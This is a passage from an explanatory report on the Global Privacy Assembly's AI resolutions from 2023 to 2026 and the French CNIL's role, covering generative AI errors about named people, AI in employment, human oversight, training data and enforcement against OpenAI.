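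The promise to enforce the law adds little, because that is already a data protection authority's job. Coordinated enforcement could have changed more for companies, since few authorities can investigate a large developer thoroughly alone. But the members only called for it, without naming a case, leader or deadline. They gave dates only for the points they had merely agreed to consider. In its account, the CNIL sounded more certain about the first of these, a report on the group's work, which it said "will shortly be presented".

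### A false statement about a named person

Suppose a developer copies millions of web pages and trains a language model on them. One page is a newspaper article about an accountant in Lyon who gave evidence against a colleague, who then lost his licence. A provider builds a chatbot on the model and sells it to a recruitment agency, the deployer. When the accountant applies for a job, the agency asks the chatbot about her, and it replies that she lost her licence for misconduct.

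The article was true, so filtering out false training data would not have helped. The model generates likely sequences of words, and it combined her name with what happened to someone else. The Assembly noted that this problem, known as "hallucination", can occur even when the training data is good.

Under the resolution, the developer should have acted long before the agency asked its question. It needed a legal basis for copying and using the article, even though anyone could read it online. It had to carry out an impact assessment before training and consider whether it needed people's names. It should have recorded its sources and tested whether the model produces false statements about people. It must not advertise the model as accurate without evidence.

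The provider must warn the agency that the chatbot can make false statements about people, and explain what it has done to reduce the risk. It should add safeguards such as output filters, and work with the other two companies to monitor the chatbot's answers once it is in use.

The agency should assess the risks of using a chatbot to research candidates, and must tell candidates that it does so. The Assembly also made deployers, such as the agency, responsible for explaining how training uses personal data. This is odd, because the agency knows less about the training than anyone else in the chain and can only pass on what the developer discloses.

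All three must let the accountant see, correct and erase her data where the law gives her those rights. They should cooperate on this, but the resolution does not specify which of them must answer her letter.

In France the GDPR does more to settle that. It places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The developer is normally the controller for scraping and training, and the agency for its research on candidates. The provider may be a controller as well, or may only process data on the agency's instructions. The CNIL can enforce some of the Assembly's demands against these companies but not others:

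| Demand | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for scraping and training | Enforceable under Article 6 |
| Impact assessment before training | Enforceable under Article 35 if the use is likely to pose a high risk |
| Informing the accountant | Enforceable under Articles 13 and 14, with exceptions, for instance where contacting everyone in a dataset would take disproportionate effort |
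| Correcting or erasing the statement | Enforceable under Articles 16 and 17; Article 5 also requires accuracy |
| Documentation | Partly enforceable: a controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, but has no general duty to publish its sources and licences |
| Proof of safety before launch | No general duty, although Articles 25 and 32 require privacy by design and data security |
| Independent external audits | No general duty, but the CNIL can carry out its own inspections |
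| Lower energy consumption | Not a GDPR matter |

The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) holds that scraping generally relies on legitimate interest, so the developer does not need the accountant's consent. But the developer must take additional measures to limit the effect on people like her. According to CADE's *France's data watchdog issues AI guidance on legal basis and web scraping*, these include setting criteria for what to collect, excluding sensitive categories and promptly deleting irrelevant data.

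The EU may write this legal basis for AI into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a proposal to do so, but the European Parliament did not expect to settle its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

Correction is the hardest part in practice. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* confirms that people have rights over training datasets and any model that is not anonymous. It also recognises "particular and unprecedented difficulties" with models and accepts "realistic and proportionate solutions".

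*CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, an analysis of the guidance, describes two such solutions, retraining the model and filtering. Retraining is expensive and might not help the accountant, because the article behind the error was accurate. A filter can stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, but it doesn't change the model, and a differently worded question might get past it.

If the agency had connected the chatbot to its own database and the false statement came from there, the accountant would have to send her request to the agency, not to the model's developer. She may have no way of knowing this. The Assembly's call for cooperation would help her, since a developer that received her request could pass it on to the agency.

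Real complaints have raised similar issues. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that the CNIL began examining five complaints about ChatGPT in April 2023, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT's invented information breached EU privacy rules, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

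### AI in employment and the 2022 survey

The resolution on employment covers every stage from recruitment to dismissal, and includes gig workers. The Assembly acknowledged that AI could make decisions more efficient, but was concerned that employers would use it to monitor people excessively or to judge them in ways that nobody could explain or challenge.

The text has 13 points, several of which deal with the unequal power of employers and workers. Consent is a poor legal basis in this setting because an employee or candidate may not feel free to refuse. Before introducing a system, employers should tell workers and unions about it and explain how it ranks people, assigns tasks or evaluates performance. Unions should also take part in decisions about using AI to manage work.

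A person affected by a decision should be able to see both the data the employer collected and what the system inferred from it. An explanation should cover the person's own case as well as how the system works in general. The person should be able to contest the decision and have a human review it properly, with a record of the review. Reviewers need training because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily (automation bias).

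The Assembly went further than the GDPR in one respect. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer may avoid it by giving a human real influence over the outcome. The Assembly referred to decisions based "solely or primarily" on automated means, which would cover decisions by a manager who only occasionally changes an automated ranking.

The Assembly took its firmest position in the preamble, not in the 13 points. It considered systems that infer workers' emotions, and biometric categorisation more generally, to be high-risk, and said employers should "in most cases" not be allowed to use them. Any exceptions would need safeguards, including robust tests of whether the technology works.

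The members urged organisations to take the text into account, called on one another to help organisations do so, and promised to update their survey "when appropriate". Unlike the generative AI resolution, this one does not commit them to enforcing the law.

The survey ran from 11 to 25 May 2022, according to the report attached to the resolution, although an introductory note gives the period as May to July. The ICO and the BfDI led the survey. All members of the Assembly received the questions, but only 29 replied, 20 of them from Europe and none from Africa, so the results mainly reflect the views of European regulators.

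The authorities considered monitoring to be the riskiest use of AI at work, closely followed by hiring. They could each choose up to three main risks from a list:

| Risk | Authorities choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 15 |
| Bias and discrimination | 10 |
| Failure to consider whether AI is necessary and proportionate | 9 |
| Lack of meaningful human intervention | 8 |
| Lack of a valid legal basis | 6 |

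None chose "broader human rights implications", an option that included freedom of association. The resolution still mentions unions repeatedly, so the drafters did not simply turn the most popular answers into principles. They may have drawn on replies to another question, in which authorities suggested letting workers' representatives request information about algorithms.

Only eight authorities had published relevant policies or guidance, and eight reported investigations or legal action in their countries. The cases included delivery companies' use of drivers' data, the analysis of voices and faces in video interviews, and data mining to find employees whose sick leave might be unjustified. One system predicted whether an applicant would turn down a job offer. Some authorities doubted the scientific basis of products marketed as predicting a candidate's character or performance.

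The report describes three cases of actual or possible harm to individuals. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after evidence that it was biased against women; the tool allegedly marked down applications containing the word "women's". A Dutch court considered whether Uber had deactivated some drivers through a solely automated decision, and whether it had given them meaningful information about the logic behind it. In Italy, the Garante fined food delivery companies over an automated scoring system that assigned delivery slots and excluded some riders from work.

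### The resolution on global standards

The Assembly also updated the general data protection principles it had adopted in Madrid in 2009. A working group chaired by the ICO, with the CNIL among its members, prepared the new text after conducting its own survey, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Frameworks and Standards Working Group Report* (2023). The additions include privacy by design and default, a right to move personal data between services, and rules for profiling and automated decisions, all of which were already in the GDPR.

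## How the Assembly and the CNIL followed up the 2023 resolutions

The Assembly's members had agreed in Bermuda to "consider" presenting an interim report on generative AI in 2024. The AI Working Group took on the report, and the CNIL led the work with help from Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which by then had joined the CNIL and the EDPS as a co-chair of the group.

### The 2024 survey and interim report

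The Global Privacy Assembly reported in October 2024 that the group had wanted one lead author and at least five contributors, but too few members could spare the resources. The CNIL and the PIPC instead surveyed members about their work on generative AI and, in particular, how they were implementing the 2023 resolution.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* names the sixteen authorities that replied. The working group had 40 members at the time, counting the CNIL and the EDPS in addition to the 38 on its list. None of the respondents is from an EU country, and only two, Canada's federal authority and Japan's, belong to the G7 Roundtable. The report also describes what the CNIL, the EDPS and Britain's ICO had done, although they are not listed as respondents.

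The working group concluded that "only a small number of members" had done specific work on generative AI. The true number may be higher, because more than half the group did not reply. The Garante, for example, is missing from the list, although it had temporarily restricted ChatGPT. Some respondents partly explained the low activity by saying that most of the AI complaints they received concerned facial recognition, not chatbots.

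The report covers new AI laws, guidance, support for organisations and enforcement. Much of the guidance predates the resolution. Guernsey, Japan, New Zealand and Korea all published texts on AI between May and September 2023, and Hong Kong had issued its first guidance in 2021. The clearest sign of direct influence is in Kenya, where the authority advises organisations to follow international standards on generative AI, "notably the GPA resolution". Canada's federal, provincial and territorial authorities issued joint principles two months after the Bermuda meeting, under nine headings that resemble the Assembly's. But the federal authority had co-sponsored the resolution, so the resemblance may only mean that the same regulators expressed the same views in both texts.

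In July 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly published the working group's next report. It still lists the interim report as unfinished work under the CNIL, to be presented that September. The entry repeats a sentence from the 2024 report word for word, so it may be left over rather than a plan for a second survey.

The group postponed two other projects to its next work plan because they had no leader. One concerned discrimination in insurance. The other would have established which authorities could audit AI systems, what audits they had done and what tools they used. The ICO, the German BfDI and the Kenyan authority had offered to take part in the audit project, but nobody would lead it, even though the Assembly had asked companies in 2023 to allow external audits.

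The group added a project, led by the employment resolution's three sponsors, on how members were implementing that resolution. Hong Kong's authority, a new co-chair, proposed a checklist for organisations whose employees use generative AI. The group also planned to keep a list of every authority's AI guidelines and update it twice a year.

### The resolution on training data

The Assembly met in Seoul from 15 to 19 September 2025 and adopted three resolutions, two of them on AI. It had adopted five in 2024 and seven in 2023, on a much wider range of subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) interprets the change as regulators narrowing their focus to AI and to specific problems within it.

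The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) deals with training AI models. Australia's authority submitted it, and the CNIL was one of 15 co-sponsors. The Assembly repeated that developers need a legal basis for using public data, and added that they should consider whether they could train the model without personal data. It also raised a problem it had not mentioned in 2023, the "distilling" of data from AI models. A developer can put many questions to someone else's model and train a new one on the answers. The new model may then contain personal data that the first one memorised, even though the new model's developer never collected that data from a website or a person.

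The Assembly was more realistic about accuracy than it had been in Bermuda, where it told companies to filter false information out of training data. It now asked developers to take "reasonable steps" in proportion to the risk, such as using good datasets and properly testing the model's output.

The Assembly also strengthened its promise on enforcement. In 2023 it had called on its members to coordinate, and in Seoul it resolved to "coordinate enforcement efforts on generative AI technologies", but it again named no company, lead authority or deadline. The members acknowledged that such enforcement is difficult partly because their own resources are limited and they supervise "well-resourced entities".

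The American FTC abstained on both AI resolutions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes no other abstention in the public documents. The FTC's abstention matters more than a single abstention usually would, because many of the largest AI developers are American.

### What counts as human oversight

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) came from a project in the AI Working Group. Canada's federal authority submitted it, and the CNIL was one of 13 co-sponsors. The resolution develops the demand in the 2023 employment resolution that a trained person should properly review automated decisions about workers.

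Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves the rankings. Under the resolution, the recruiter should have enough time for each case, understand the system's weaknesses and be free to overrule it without fear of consequences. The company should judge recruiters on how carefully they check, not on whether they agree with the software. It can test them by "secret shopping", inserting deliberately wrong decisions to see whether the recruiters notice. If there are too many decisions to check individually, the company should consider other methods, such as checking a sample.

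The Assembly distinguished review, which a person can request after a decision, from oversight, which continues throughout the process. It also warned that oversight cannot make up for bad design or for a company using a system for the wrong task.

The most important legal point is in the preamble, where the Assembly considered a decision "fully automated" if it lacks meaningful human oversight. On that reading, an employer could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve" on each decision.

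### The joint statement on data governance

Twenty authorities signed a text in Seoul on 17 September that was separate from the Assembly's resolutions. The CNIL, the PIPC and the Australian, British and Irish authorities had been the first to sign it that February, at an event the CNIL and the PIPC organised alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to the CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025). Later signatories included the German, Italian, Canadian and Spanish authorities.

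The *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025) is friendlier in tone to developers. In it, the authorities wrote that the rules should leave "a sufficient degree of flexibility" for innovation. They promised to work towards a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for training AI, and named consent, contractual necessity and legitimate interest as possibilities. They also promised to exchange information on proportionate safety measures, monitor AI's effects on society and reduce legal uncertainty, for instance through regulatory sandboxes. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the Assembly's three resolutions did not mention sandboxes.

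The resolution was mainly about what developers must do, while the joint statement was largely about how regulators could help them. The two texts do not contradict each other, since the statement's signatories also insisted on privacy by design and lawful training. The CNIL had a much larger part in the joint statement, which it helped launch seven months before the Assembly met. The statement also fits the aim of the CNIL's May 2023 action plan to support French and European developers.

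### Images, education and AI agents

On 23 February 2026 the EDPB backed a joint statement by the Assembly on AI-generated images and privacy, according to the EDPB's news feed, as relayed by the certification scheme Europrivacy. The EDPB's support does not by itself mean that the CNIL signed the statement.

The Assembly next met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Συμμετοχή Επιτρόπου Προστασίας Δεδομένων σε Διάσκεψη της Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). It adopted resolutions on agentic AI, AI in education, privacy-enhancing technologies and data protection in the fight against money laundering. The G7 data protection authorities (2026) had only discussed AI agents in Paris five months earlier, so the Assembly was the first of the two groups to adopt a text on them. The CNIL lists the agentic AI resolution among those the Assembly adopted, but does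 not claim to have helped write it.

The CNIL says much more about the resolution on education, which came from a working group it chairs. Its *AI and Education*, published on 3 December, lists 11 principles. Several are familiar, such as a legal basis, impact assessments and security. Others suit schools in particular. They put the child's best interests first and cover procurement and contracts for handling data. Covering procurement and contracts is sensible because a school usually buys its software and has the most influence over a supplier before it signs.

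The members made six commitments, most of them to promote the text, write further guidelines and share knowledge. They also stressed the need for a legal framework for AI in schools. In 2023 they had emphasised that existing law already applied to generative AI. The newer text doesn't contradict this, but it shows that they no longer think existing law is enough for schools.

Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) also reports that a French speaker joined a panel in Brussels on protecting children online.

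A further resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution adopted on Digital Education, Privacy and Personal Data Protection* (2025), completes the list of later texts in which the CNIL had a recorded part:

| Text | Who put it forward | CNIL's part |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on data governance, February and September 2025 | Five authorities at first, later twenty | Among the first signatories |
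| Training data, September 2025 | Australia | Co-sponsor |
| Human oversight, September 2025 | Canada, for the AI Working Group | Co-sponsor, and co-chair of the group |
| Digital education, September 2025 | The State of Mexico | Co-sponsor |
| AI in education, November 2026 | Digital Education Working Group | Chair of the group |

### The CNIL's guidance and the 2023 wording

In France, the CNIL published its AI recommendations in stages, starting with a set on creating training datasets that it put out to consultation in 2023. In July 2024 it added answers for organisations that want to use generative AI, and in February 2025 it covered people's rights and how to inform them. The CNIL's *AI* (2025) announced the last recommendations on development that July, covering data annotation, security and how to tell whether a trained model itself contains personal data. Few authorities in the interim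 report had produced anything as detailed. The CNIL also presented its work to the Assembly's AI group, as the 2023 resolution had asked members to do.

It is less clear whether this guidance fits the resolution. The Assembly had said that companies may use personal data only for specific, legitimate purposes that people could reasonably expect. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) says the CNIL will apply this principle "flexibly" to general-purpose systems. A developer who cannot foresee every use may instead describe the type of system and its main possible functions.

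This flexibility has a limit. Under the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad a purpose. A developer could probably write instead that it is training a large language model to answer questions, translate and write computer code. It would be good practice to add the riskiest foreseeable abilities and the functions the developer has deliberately excluded.

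This reading of "specific" is reasonable but generous. Almost any text could help to train a language model, so even a careful description of the model excludes very little text. In practice, the limits have to come from the CNIL's other rules, especially those on scraping.

A private developer who scrapes the web can rely on legitimate interest if the interest is lawful and clearly defined, the developer needs the personal data, and the effect on people's privacy is not disproportionate. The developer must also limit what it collects and avoid websites that block scraping by technical means, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not access.

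This fits the 2023 wording quite well. The Assembly had required a legal basis for scraping, but not specifically consent, and had objected to "indiscriminate" collection. One weakness is that the website, rather than the people it mentions, decides whether to block scraping. For example, someone named in a local newspaper cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file. The CNIL suggests letting people object before training begins, but lists this among measures that a developer "may" need, depending on the risk.

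The CNIL's guidance matches the Assembly's position less closely on datasets that someone else has compiled and put online. The CNIL tells developers to check four things: that the description mentions the data's source, that the dataset is not manifestly the product of a crime or already the subject of an official ban, that there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness, and that it contains no sensitive data or has undergone extra checks. They need not verify that the compiler met every obligation under the GDPR. Yet in the 2025 resolution, which the CNIL co-sponsored in September, the Assembly said that developers should use personal data for training only if it "has been lawfully obtained". The CNIL restated its four checks in January, though a dataset can pass them without meeting the Assembly's standard.

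The guidance on transparency is also less strict than the Assembly's text. If a developer uses many sources and cannot contact people directly, it is usually enough to post a general notice on its website that lists categories of sources or a few important examples. According to the law firm Hunton, developers do not have to keep the web addresses of their sources unless they need them for compliance. A person who suspects that a model was trained on an article about her may therefore have trouble finding out.

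Hunton also explains that a developer asked to correct or erase data in a model should weigh how sensitive the data is against the cost and technical difficulty of retraining. If retraining is not feasible, the developer may refuse, but it must keep up with research, because a better technique could later oblige it to grant the request. The CNIL's approach is compatible with the resolution, since the Assembly had called for these rights only where national law provides them, but it leaves some people unable to use their right for now.

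### Criticism from two directions

The loudest critics whom the CNIL answers argue that the GDPR is too strict for AI, and that its limits on the purpose, quantity, storage and reuse of data would hinder or even prevent research. In announcing its first recommendations, the CNIL replied that none of these limits blocks AI development if developers respect certain "red lines". They may train on very large datasets if they select the data properly, and may keep valuable datasets for a long time if they can justify it. In 2026 the CNIL called the idea that the GDPR prevents innovation in Europe a "misconception".

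The opposite objection to that reply is that the principles survive only because the CNIL has loosened them. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, welcomed the February 2025 guidance as "more pragmatic" than other regulators' positions, but saw in it a divergence within the EU that someone would have to settle. The CNIL says the requirement to define a purpose must adapt to AI "without, however, disappearing", and its ban on vague purposes supports that claim. The lenient rules on reused datasets are harder to defend, because they let a developer benefit from someone else's breach of the law as long as the breach is not obvious.

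Some of the CNIL's planned work would fill gaps in the 2023 texts. In July 2025 it promised recommendations on who is responsible for what when several companies build and adapt a model, a question the Assembly had mostly left to the companies. It was also working with the French cybersecurity agency and other partners on PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes personal data. It had begun talks with employers, unions and software developers about a framework for AI at work, 21 months after the Assembly adopted the employment resolution that the CNIL co-sponsored.

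### Enforcement and the move to Ireland

Korea's regulator, the PIPC, worked with the CNIL on the survey. The interim report records that the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about €2,400, for failing to report a data breach. The regulator went further in March 2024, after inspecting six companies that build or use large language models (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean firms Naver and Wrtn). It recommended better protection for identity and credit card numbers in training data, and told the companies to let users know if humans read their input. Canada's joint investigation of ChatGPT was still under way, and the data protection authorities of the Ibero-American network had begun their own coordinated action.

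In the EU, the authorities shared information on ChatGPT through the EDPB's task force. Their roles changed on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI gained a single EU establishment, in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads investigations of the company's cross-border activities. That authority drafts any decision, the other authorities may object, and the EDPB settles unresolved disputes.

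The task force kept handling possible breaches that had ended before that date and reported on its work in May 2024. A national authority could still punish those breaches itself, as the Garante did with the fine that the Rome court later annulled.

OpenAI had become the kind of company Denis had described to parliament a month earlier, one with its European headquarters in another member state. The CNIL can still receive complaints from people in France, object to a draft decision from the Irish regulator and, in urgent cases, take provisional measures on French territory for up to three months. It can't normally fine OpenAI on its own for what ChatGPT does across Europe.

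The interim report has no entry on the CNIL's 2023 investigation of OpenAI. Its enforcement chapter describes the Korean and Canadian cases individually but mentions EU authorities' investigations only as a group, and lists no separate French measure or result.
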